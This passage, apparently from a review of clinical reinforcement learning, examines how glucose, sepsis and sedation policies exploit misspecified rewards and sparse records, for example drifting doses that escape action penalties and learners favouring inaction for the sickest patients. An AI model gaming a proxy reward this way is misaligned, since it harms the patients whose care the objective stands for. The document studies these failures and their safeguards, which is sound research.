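The two restrictions differ in effect because small changes in dose accumulate. A controller can reduce insulin use by giving slightly less than the base policy at each step. No single dose is unusual, so a penalty on unusual actions stays small. Over the 288 steps in a day, however, the reductions add up until glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also depends on glucose levels increases when this happens, because the base policy seldom lets glucose reach those levels.

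The quantity that Laidlaw and colleagues restrict is the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

They measure the distance between two occupancy measures with the χ² divergence, which grows very fast when a policy visits situations that the base policy almost never reaches. If the proxy R̃ has correlation r with the true reward, and the policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, they prove that

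$$g_R \ge \frac{g_{\tilde R} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here g is the policy's average gain per step over the base policy, in the true reward R or the proxy R̃, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is 0.8 and a policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 means the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the policy moves further from the base policy and χ² is 4, the same proxy improvement gives a bound of (1 − 1.2)/0.8, which is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

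Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on the distance between action distributions, there is a task in which a policy scores better on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward.

The experiment gave the method an advantage it would not have in practice. The table reports the best penalty strength for each restriction, and picking the best requires the true reward, which the designer is assumed not to know. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but the formula includes the correlation r, which also depends on the true reward. A designer could estimate r by having clinicians score a sample of ordinary treatment.

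These controllers learned by trial and error, and Laidlaw and colleagues stress that offline learning faces a different problem, a lack of coverage in the data. The result still matters for offline methods that stay close to the recorded actions. This pessimism protects much better against unfamiliar doses than against a reward that favours a small, steady error.

Laidlaw and colleagues are sceptical of explicit constraints because they think these only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing limits and weights. This objection is fair for traffic and pandemic policy, two of their other test cases, but weaker for glucose, where guidelines already include numerical limits.

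### Learning from records alone

The table below compares three of the several studies that have trained offline learners on the glucose task. Time in range and time below range need separate columns because a controller can improve one while worsening the other.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) tested three standard pessimistic methods on all 30 virtual patients, using less than a tenth of the data that online reinforcement learning needed to perform stably. In the follow-up by Emerson and colleagues, patients mark stretches of their past records as good or bad, and the learner adjusts a controller to fit those preferences. The study tested this on three virtual patients with simulated markings. In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (2026), Deng, Arao and colleagues started with real records from six people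 who wore glucose sensors, insulin pumps and fitness bands. They fitted a separate model of the body to each person and tested the learned dosing on these models.

| Study | Time in range | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|
| *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* | 65.3%, against 61.6% for the strongest comparison | No associated increase in low-glucose events |
| Emerson and colleagues | Up 3.8 to 6.4 points when preferences favoured it | Time below range down 0.6 points when preferences favoured that |
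| Deng and colleagues | Higher than in the records for all six people | Time below range lower, but mostly one person had lows |

The first row is the most reassuring because its gain of 3.7 points, about 53 minutes a day, did not come from pushing glucose dangerously low.

The two figures for Emerson and colleagues come from different controllers, so they do not show that one controller achieved both. Three of the ways of marking records aimed at time in range. Of these, the one with the largest gain, 6.4 points, also had the highest total Magni risk, 24,180 over a ten-day run. The one with the smallest gain had a total of 17,560, and a controller without preferences had 20,680. More time in range came with a worse overall risk in at least one case, though it is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether low or high glucose was responsible.

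In the same study, Emerson and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong reward by reversing a growing share of the preference labels, so that good stretches counted as bad. Performance deteriorated badly only when all the labels were reversed. The researchers suggest this is because offline learning's pessimism keeps the controller close to the behaviour in the records. Their design also constrains the controller by penalising it for departing from another controller trained on the Magni risk.

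That anchoring blocks useful changes as well as harmful ones. When the preferences favored more insulin in the two hours before regular meals, the controller mostly added it after the meals instead. Time in range after meals still rose from 33.2% to 44.2%. The PID controller that produced the records varied its doses only half as much before meals as after them, which may have left the learner with too little evidence about early doses.

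Deng and colleagues use a reward that subtracts a penalty based on the glucose reading. Between 80 and 180 mg/dL, the penalty grows with distance from 120, up to 0.25. Outside that range, it is a flat 10. A reading of 181 is therefore penalized as much as a reading of 40, although the low reading is more than twenty times as dangerous by the Magni risk measure. A learner with this reward would accept an hour of severe low glucose to avoid slightly more than an hour just above 180. The study reports no such trade, and for the five people whose trouble was mainly high glucose, more insulin was usually the right answer. But the reward offers little protection to a patient who is prone to lows. Deng and colleagues say their evidence is stronger for managing high glucose than for preventing low glucose.

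Smoothing the records and reducing them to one reading per hour may also have hidden some lows in their data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used the UVA/Padova simulator to study the effects of this kind of processing. If a patient spends half an hour at 60 mg/dL and half an hour at 110, the hourly average is a healthy 85, and the low disappears from the record. Resampling can also reverse cause and effect. When glucose drops and the pump then cuts the insulin within the same hour, the processed record pairs the reduced dose with the earlier low, as though the dose had caused it. Offline learners generally did worse when trained on resampled records. More records of the same kind would not help, since each contains the same distortion.

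### Limits that hold for one patient and fail for the next

The objectives discussed so far either left out the safety limit or penalized violations of it. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that instead set the limit as a threshold on expected total cost. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. The program recommends meal-time insulin and food, and the virtual patient does not always comply.

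Each policy trained on one patient from its group and then treated nine others. Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83 to 89% of the time on the training patients but 74 to 78% on the new ones, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points each. Their average score on a risk index similar to Magni's rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. Kwon and colleagues had aimed for a risk index below 5 and more than 80% of time in range, so all seven met both targets in training and missed both on the new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, failed even in training, with 37% of time in range.

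This problem came from training on a single patient, not from the objective. The expected cost in the constraint depends on how that patient's body responds to insulin, and a dose that is safe for one person can be too much for another. In terms of the dosing example, the limit was correct, but the risk was estimated from too narrow a sample. Further exploration on the one patient would not have shown the learners how the other nine would respond.

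Training on only one patient is a harsh test, and the evaluations also ran for seven days instead of the one-day episodes used in training, which may account for part of the decline. Fox and colleagues saw milder effects when they moved controllers between patients of the same age group. Before any training on the new patient, none of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. After a short period of further training, the failure rate rose to 0.5%, and it later settled at 0.22%. They suspect that the extra training taught the controllers to dose too aggressively. But they counted only glucose below 5 mg/dL as catastrophic failure, and a controller can spend much less time in the target range without glucose ever approaching that level.

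### Checking each dose before the patient gets it

Kwon and colleagues respond with a *predictive shield*, a program that sits between the trained policy and the patient and doesn't require retraining the policy. It uses a separate neural network, which adapts to each patient from recent readings, to forecast glucose up to two hours ahead. The shield's action depends on the current glucose level.

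- Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends fast-acting carbohydrates, for example 15 grams, and blocks all insulin.
- From 60 up to 80 mg/dL, it stops checking forecasts and leaves the decision to the policy. In this band small errors in the forecast had made it overreact, with repeated and unnecessary advice to eat.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly, combines each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the result. It marks down any combination whose forecast dips below 80 or climbs past an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

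Low glucose is usually defined as below 70 mg/dL, so the threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 for forecasting errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with a probability of at least, say, 95%, then any action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 over the forecast period with at least the same probability.

The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. It covers only actions that pass, and the shield makes the others less likely without forbidding them. It adds a bonus or penalty M(s, a) to the logarithm of the policy's own probability and rescales:

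$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{M(s,a)}$$

A penalty of M = −5, for example, makes an action about 150 times less likely relative to an unpenalised one. If the policy strongly favoured a dangerous dose before the penalty, it keeps some of that preference. The guarantee also does not cover glucose levels from 60 to 80 mg/dL, where the shield is off, although part of that range already counts as low glucose.

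The largest gains came in patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump. Time in range rose by 13.5 points, to 95%, for an algorithm called CPO, and by 14.2 points, to 93%, for PPO-Lag, which adjusts its penalty weight during training. The paper highlights these as gains of 13 to 14%. The risk index fell by 2.8 points for CPO and 2.4 points for PPO-Lag. The index weights low glucose more heavily than high, so the extra time in range is unlikely to have come with more lows.

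The shield helped the other patient groups less. In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms improved by 3 to 8 points, about 6 on average, and the other two became very slightly worse. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the gains ranged from under 1 point to almost 12, and for three algorithms glucose swung more widely with the shield than without it.

A cruder shield with fixed rules often did harm. When glucose was high, it made a large correction that pushed glucose too low. The low reading then triggered advice to eat, which raised glucose again. This shield outperformed the predictive shield only when the underlying policy was very poor, as with PCPO, because the predictive shield adjusts the policy's own action preferences and can help little when those are bad.

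A shield enforces the limit outside the objective, so it can catch a dangerous dose whether a bad reward or a bad value estimate led the policy to choose it. But the shield relies on a learned forecast, which can be wrong in the same way as a value estimate. Kwon and colleagues trained and tested their forecasting model on data from the same simulator they used for the policies, and they warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its predictions.

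## Sepsis treatment: the AI Clinician and its audits

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls too low to supply them. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow them. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, while too much can fill the lungs with fluid or cause a stroke. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient, and doctors' practices vary widely.

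Researchers could test the glucose controllers on simulated patients, but Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that no sepsis simulator is good enough to explore safety limits this way. All the results below therefore come from hospital records or models fitted to them, and nobody in these studies received treatment on a program's advice.

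### A reward for survival alone

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the AI Clinician, a widely cited offline learner for this task, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, they summarised 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, every four hours for up to three days around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became one state.

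Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level was a dose of zero, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses that doctors had given. The top levels were more than 530 millilitres of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute.

Komorowski and colleagues then counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. The counts gave a table of probabilities T, from which the value of an action follows:

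$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here R(s′) is the reward for reaching state s′, V(s′) is the value of that state under the current policy, and γ is 0.99. The algorithm started from a random policy, computed these values and chose the highest-valued action in every state. It repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

The AI Clinician's reward was zero until the end of a patient's record, then +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. It included no physiological limits. The final reward was +100 both for a survivor who had a stroke during treatment and for one who recovered fully.

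The researchers did take two precautions. They excluded choices with fewer than five records in a given state, a rule much like the minimum count in the dosing example. They also removed patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life.

On a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals, the AI Clinician had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. The outcome here was survival to hospital discharge instead of 90-day survival. If the AI Clinician's estimate were right, roughly 8% of patients or fewer would have died, about half the actual 16.4%. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Komorowski and colleagues said the system needed prospective trials before anyone could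 rely on these estimates.

### Why inaction can look best for the sickest

A few months earlier, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had described a fault in policies for the same task. This larger group included three developers of the AI Clinician, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal. They trained policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the Boston database, with the same 25 actions and a reward for survival. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores on SOFA, a standard measure of how badly the organs are failing.

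This makes no clinical sense, but it follows from the records. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment gets a low value estimate. That estimate may be accurate, since these patients are very ill. But hardly anyone this ill went untreated, so the records contain almost no evidence of how badly inaction would turn out.

Suppose 60% of the patients in some state die despite aggressive treatment. The treatment is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 on the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring discounting. If the learner starts every estimate at zero and has no record of an untreated patient in that state, its estimate for doing nothing stays at zero, so it ranks doing nothing above treatment. Having a few such records may not help. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises earlier work that attributes the problem to the contrast between common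 actions with consistently low rewards and rare actions with high but noisy estimates.

This is data exploitation, because untreated patients would almost certainly survive less often than predicted. A rule requiring treatment when blood pressure is low would block many of these recommendations but would not correct the survival estimate behind them.

Gottesman and colleagues also saw an error in the opposite direction. A learner they trained to control only intubation, the placing of a breathing tube, recommended it noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When they gave the learner control of fluids and vasopressors as well, the overuse disappeared. The cause was the limited list of actions, which a developer might not think to check when a policy seems too aggressive.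 Changing the reward to discourage intubation could have reduced the overuse without adding the missing treatments.

### One patient's chart and the developers' reply

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) looked for the same kind of fault in the AI Clinician. The original code was not yet available, so they built their own version from the published description. They used records from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided them into one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones.

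Jeter and colleagues then plotted their policy's advice for a single patient against *mean arterial pressure*, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, which sepsis treatment usually aims to keep at or above 65 mmHg. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's pressure was below this target for long stretches, yet the policy recommended no treatment. They blamed both the way the model represented patients and the method used to estimate the policy's value. They also objected that rewarding only long-term survival gives no direct credit for correcting low blood pressure.

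Their other evidence came from the original paper, which used 500 versions of the model. In most of them, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment.

In their published reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) rejected the single chart as evidence because it came from a different model trained on different patients, and because any policy will have outliers. They added that the human doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little change in dose, which suggests that something outside the records explained the case.

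They added that the AI Clinician could not choose very rare actions, because they had excluded those actions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. The policy of giving no drugs was scored only on patients who had received none, and those patients were the healthiest. If the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would have recommended no treatment most of the time, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

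The reply is convincing about the chart, which cannot show how the AI Clinician would have treated that patient. Its answer on rare actions is weaker because, by the same figures, doctors had taken the recommended action at most 5% of the time in 237 states, almost a third of the total.

The two groups also disagreed about whether the reward should include blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues cited randomised trials that found no difference in deaths between higher and lower pressure targets, and others in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to worse survival. If low pressure matters only because it can kill, a survival reward already accounts for it, and an extra term could make the policy worse. But the reward does not account for lasting harm to survivors, such as a stroke or kidney damage, so the case for a separate limit is stronger for those harms.

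### Six records against 161

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, used the AI Clinician's public code to rebuild it on 20,090 admissions. They searched for states where the recommended action was both rare and much more aggressive than usual care. In one such state, most patients had nearly normal measurements apart from a mildly raised white blood cell count. Clinicians most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a moderate dose of vasopressor.

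Doctors chose the recommended action in 6 of the 632 visits to this state, one more than the minimum of five, and all six patients survived. The usual treatment was recorded 161 times, with 148 survivors and 13 deaths. A learner that compares only the averages ranks the recommended action higher, because its survival rate is 100%, compared with about 92% for the usual treatment.

Six survivors are very weak evidence. If the rare treatment had the same 92% survival rate as the usual one, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. By the confidence bound from the dosing example, the records are compatible with a death rate as high as 39% for the rare treatment, compared with 8% for the usual one.

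Other states showed the same pattern. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, the data held an average of 6.4 records of it per state, compared with 154.5 of the doctors' usual choice. Those states made up 26% of the training data. In 99 of them, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose.

The small samples here pushed the policy towards too much treatment, whereas the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained gave the sickest patients too little. Sparse data can push a policy in either direction, because clinicians rarely treat relatively healthy patients aggressively and rarely leave the sickest untreated. A critic who checks only for withheld treatment could therefore miss overtreatment.

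Ji and colleagues compared the model's simulated courses of illness with the medical notes of real patients. One woman was recovering well from heart surgery, and doctors had already stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both at larger doses, probably raising her risk of fluid in the lungs. In some simulations she then left intensive care within four hours while still on vasopressors, which real patients normally stop taking before they leave.

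The way the original researchers prepared the data partly explains this. They cut every record off after 20 steps. If a patient was still in intensive care, the processed record jumped to survival or death at 90 days, as though the stay had ended there. The model could therefore learn that a patient on strong support might be discharged at any moment. Patients were on vasopressors at the end of 4.9% of the training records that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 52.8% of the simulations that ended the same way. Ji and colleagues suspected that the four-hour steps also contributed, because a patient who needed vasopressors only briefly at the start of a step would appear to be on them throughout.

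Jeter and colleagues described a distortion like the one that hourly averages cause in glucose records. If a patient's blood pressure drops and a vasopressor restores it within the same four-hour window, the summary of that window may show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug.

### Confounding by severity

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the learner does not separate patients by how ill they are, this confounding by severity can make treatment look harmful even when it helps everyone.

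To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose one state contains 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, and the learner cannot tell the two groups apart. Treatment lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in both groups. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
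| Severely ill | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| All | 500 | 205 (41%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |

Treated patients do better than untreated patients in both groups, but much worse in the bottom row. On the AI Clinician's scale, treatment scores 18 and no treatment scores 52, so the learner withholds treatment from everyone. As with the 500 misleading insulin records, more data of the same kind would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong answer.

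Recording each patient's severity of illness helps only if the state preserves it. The AI Clinician's 48 variables included several measures of severity, but clustering replaced them all with a single group number. Gottesman and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of summary by dividing patients into 100 groups and repeating the clustering from different random starts. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices, and agreement fell to 14% with 200 groups. Random choices among the 25 actions would agree 4% of the time. The low agreement shows that much of each policy depended on an arbitrary detail of the clustering.

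The variables omitted some causes of death. Ji and colleagues examined another patient, who had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment. All five simulations of the AI Clinician's policy that started from his first recorded state ended in survival, although changing his fluids and vasopressors could not have treated the tumour.

It is hard to say how far confounding by severity affected the AI Clinician. Confounding should bias a policy against both fluids and vasopressors, but the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so confounding cannot be the main influence on those doses. It would produce the lower fluid doses, but Komorowski and colleagues cite a small randomised trial in which patient outcomes pointed towards a benefit from restricting fluid. The policy may have been right about fluids, but its training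 records are not enough to determine this.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured how much of an apparent gain can come from severity. The study examined the choice of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, using data on 44,894 patients in a Korean registry. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, with one point separating no symptoms from death, and included further adjustments for death, very good recovery and early deterioration. The learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the physicians by a standard estimate, a small difference, but with a p-value of 0.0002.

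Rhee then changed the reward to measure how much better or worse each patient did than their condition at admission predicted. The gain fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment may also remove some real benefit from treatment, but Rhee estimates that loss at about a quarter, and the gain fell by three quarters. Although the data included stroke severity throughout, the original reward still gave credit for a good prognosis, and the large size of the registry made the resulting gain look reliable.

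Comfort care causes a related problem. When doctors and families decide to stop prolonging life, the patient is usually very ill and doctors reduce the drugs. The AI Clinician's exclusion rule removed only patients who had received vasopressors, had stopped them by the end of data collection and died within 24 hours of the end of collection. Patients who moved to comfort care without ever receiving a vasopressor would stay in the data.

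Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, argue that a policy can learn this withdrawal as if it were treatment. They trained a policy to reproduce clinicians' doses in the Boston records, then varied the recorded level of lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and left everything else unchanged. Higher lactate normally calls for more intensive treatment, but the policy reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels and partly reversed the reduction at extreme ones.

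The policy's standard scores did not reveal its unexpected response to lactate. The policy matched clinicians' doses more closely than a second system that responded to lactate in the expected direction, and its estimated value was slightly higher. Comfort care is a plausible explanation for the unexpected response, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it because they did not identify the comfort-care patients in the data. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations of measurements that few real patients would have.

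If their explanation is right, keeping the learned policy close to the recorded actions would offer little protection, because the harmful pattern is already in the records. The learner would need data on which decisions were meant to help the patient survive.

### Four hazards and a penalty

Festor and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, audited the policy for unsafe decisions. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures in the table are in mmHg.

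| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 decision points |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | About 54% of 661 |
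| Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

The researchers varied the pressure thresholds because medicine has no agreed cut-offs for low and high pressure. In three of the four situations, the AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than the clinicians did. The difference was not statistically significant in the third row of the table, which had by far the fewest cases.

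They then trained a modified policy with a reward that subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the records met one of the four definitions. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy's behaviour. The next table gives the results across all 984,269 decision points.

| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
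| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained with the penalty | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

At least by these definitions, a policy with no physiological limit in its reward was therefore somewhat safer than the recorded clinicians. A policy does not necessarily break a limit that its reward leaves out, because if very low blood pressure often leads to death, a reward for survival already discourages it to some extent.

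The improvement was small, however. The original policy made 6.6% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians. Adding the penalty removed another 1,150 hazardous decisions, about 6% of the original policy's total. Festor and colleagues report a combined reduction of 12% relative to the clinicians. They trained the modified policy with Q-learning, while the 2018 system used a different algorithm, so the penalty may not account for the whole change.

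These counts describe the AI Clinician's advice in situations that arose under the clinicians' treatment. If the AI Clinician had been treating the patients, its earlier doses would have changed their later blood pressure. Dangerous situations might then have been more or less common, and the audit cannot measure that.

### Why most of the hazards remained

Survival and death are 200 points apart on the original scale, so the 30-point penalty for a hazardous decision is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. Ignoring discounting, the policy will still choose a hazardous action if the action is estimated to improve the chance of survival by more than that. This is true even when the estimate is false, and the six-patient example shows how easily false estimates arise.

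The clustering may have weakened the penalty much further. If the retrained system kept the 750 states, each state would mix patients whose measurements differ, and the learner would average their rewards. Suppose a state contains 100 records of untreated patients, and only ten of them had a blood pressure below 55. The penalty applies to those ten, so the average penalty for withholding treatment in that state is 3 points, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of survival.

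A policy that receives only the group number must also give the same advice to a patient with a blood pressure of 50 mmHg as to one at 70 in the same group. No penalty could make it treat one and not the other. A separate check on each patient's actual blood pressure could allow different treatment, as the glucose shield did with its forecasts. A later sepsis system applies explicit limits of this kind.

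The estimated values are too implausible to support Festor and colleagues' conclusion that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. If the scale is still ±100 for survival and death, an average of 99.5 for the policy means almost every patient survives, and an average of 0 for the clinicians means about half of their patients died. In the 2018 study's version of the Boston data, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days, which would put the clinicians' average near 62 before discounting. Gottesman and colleagues had already found that estimates of this kind were unreliable for sepsis policies.

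The fall from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret because, as Festor and colleagues note, the new reward subtracts points for hazardous decisions, so the value would fall even if just as many patients survived. The published figures do not show how much of the 9.5-point drop comes from these penalties and how much from a lower expected survival rate.

### What counts as a hazard

One definition of a hazardous decision, leaving blood pressure below 55 untreated, accounted for 15,630 of the clinicians' 21,489 hazardous decisions (73%). Clinicians left pressure this low untreated more than half the time, which suggests either widespread neglect or a definition that leaves out something they knew.

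Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when clinicians would make each hazardous decision. The features associated with leaving low blood pressure untreated included lower SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation, so doctors may have accepted low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life also probably remained in the data despite the exclusions, and doctors could have deliberately withheld treatment from them.

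The other definitions have similar exceptions. After some brain haemorrhages, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure above normal with vasopressors. Central venous pressure is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient needs, but Festor and colleagues used it because the records contained nothing better.

Doctors reasonably cross the thresholds for hazardous decisions in some patients, so the thresholds are too crude to serve as safety limits. A policy can reduce its count of hazardous decisions by overtreating patients whose doctors had good reason to wait. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly in response to the undertreatment penalties. The study did not compare patient outcomes after hazardous and safe decisions, so it cannot show whether this change would prevent harm.

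Whether a policy looks safer than clinicians also depends on the choice of hazards. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) examined a different sepsis policy that used a neural network and a reward with extra terms for organ failure and lactate. They looked for sudden changes in vasopressor dose of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive steps. A sharp fall can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

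The clinicians made at least one such change in 3% of the 2,160 test patients, while the policy would have done so in 35%. After Jia and colleagues modified the policy, its rate fell to 8%. The four-hazard audit checks each decision separately, so a jump from no vasopressor to a high dose at normal blood pressure would pass it. The AI Clinician's original reward did not penalise such jumps either.

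## Intensive-care sedation trained to reduce pain alone

The AI Clinician's reward depended only on whether the patient survived. A study of pain relief instead used a reward based on an hourly measurement, with no term for survival. Many intensive care patients are in pain, and doctors treat them with opioids such as morphine and fentanyl, often alongside sedatives. Too low a dose leaves the patient suffering, while too high a dose can dangerously slow breathing or lower blood pressure.

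In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths. They used records of 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults at the Boston hospital that supplied the AI Clinician's training data. Earlier systems for this task used at most 6,843 stays, and none included survival in the reward. All the results come from past records, and neither policy was used to treat patients.

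### One learner, two rewards

Every hour, the policy sets doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative: propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. It works from the patient's history of vital signs, laboratory results, pain reports and earlier doses. The reward at hour t of a stay lasting T hours is

$$r_t = -\,w_p\,\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{p_t}{p_{\max}} \;-\; w_m\,\mathbf{1}\{t = T-1\}\,m$$

Here p_t is the reported pain and p_max is the top of the pain scale. The value of m is 1 if the patient died at any time up to 30 days after discharge, and 0 otherwise. The weights w_p and w_m set the importance of pain and death, and the penalty for death applies only in the last hour.

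Policy A has w_m = 0, so deaths do not affect its reward. Policy B has w_m = 10w_p. Romero-Hernández and Camara say this weighting prioritises survival, because the penalty for one death is larger than the reward for any amount of pain relief. But like any fixed penalty, it still trades pain relief against the risk of death. Ignoring discounting, going from the worst possible pain throughout the stay to none raises the expected reward as much as lowering the risk of death by ten percentage points.

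Discounting reduces the weight given to death in long stays. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a penalty at the end of a one-week stay counts for 19% of its full value at admission, while the pain term, spread over the week, keeps about 49%. At admission, complete pain relief therefore offsets an increase of about 26 percentage points in the risk of death. The researchers chose the ratio of ten by how well the networks fitted held-out data, which has no bearing on how much risk a patient should accept for less pain.

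### Close to the clinicians, in different directions

The learner has two protections against data exploitation. It trains two value estimators and uses the lower estimate, and it penalises the policy for departing from the clinicians' doses. The policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2\big]$$

where a is the dose that the clinician gave and λ sets the influence of the value estimate. For one drug, and a network flexible enough to treat each state separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

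$$\pi(s) = \bar a(s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}$$

with ā(s) the clinicians' average dose in that state. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves from that average, but the reward determines the direction. If more opioid predicts less pain, a policy trained on pain alone moves towards more opioid.

Both policies stayed close to the clinicians on average, but the agreement score is lenient. It equals 1 minus the difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's, divided by the largest dose on record and averaged over drugs and hours. If clinicians give 5% of the largest dose on average, a policy that gives nothing still scores 0.95.

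The policies differed most in patients with many other illnesses, as measured by the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index. Neither policy received diagnoses, so each must have inferred the burden of illness from the patient's history.

| | Policy A: pain only | Policy B: pain and death |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids in patients with more illnesses | More | Less |
| Propofol in patients with more illnesses | Less | More sustained |
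| Correlation of clinicians' agreement with death | +0.119 | −0.316 |
| Correlation of clinicians' agreement with total pain | Negative | More strongly negative |

The difference in doses is the study's most reliable finding. Both policies were trained with the same data and closeness penalty, so the reward is the most likely cause. However, Romero-Hernández and Camara compare only one policy of each kind, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

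Staying close to the data therefore did not prevent the choice of objective from causing harm. The records include opioid-heavy treatment, so A could favour it without recommending anything absent from the data. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar weakness in glucose control, where small changes in dose kept a closeness penalty low but together caused harm.

### Does agreement with A mean more deaths?

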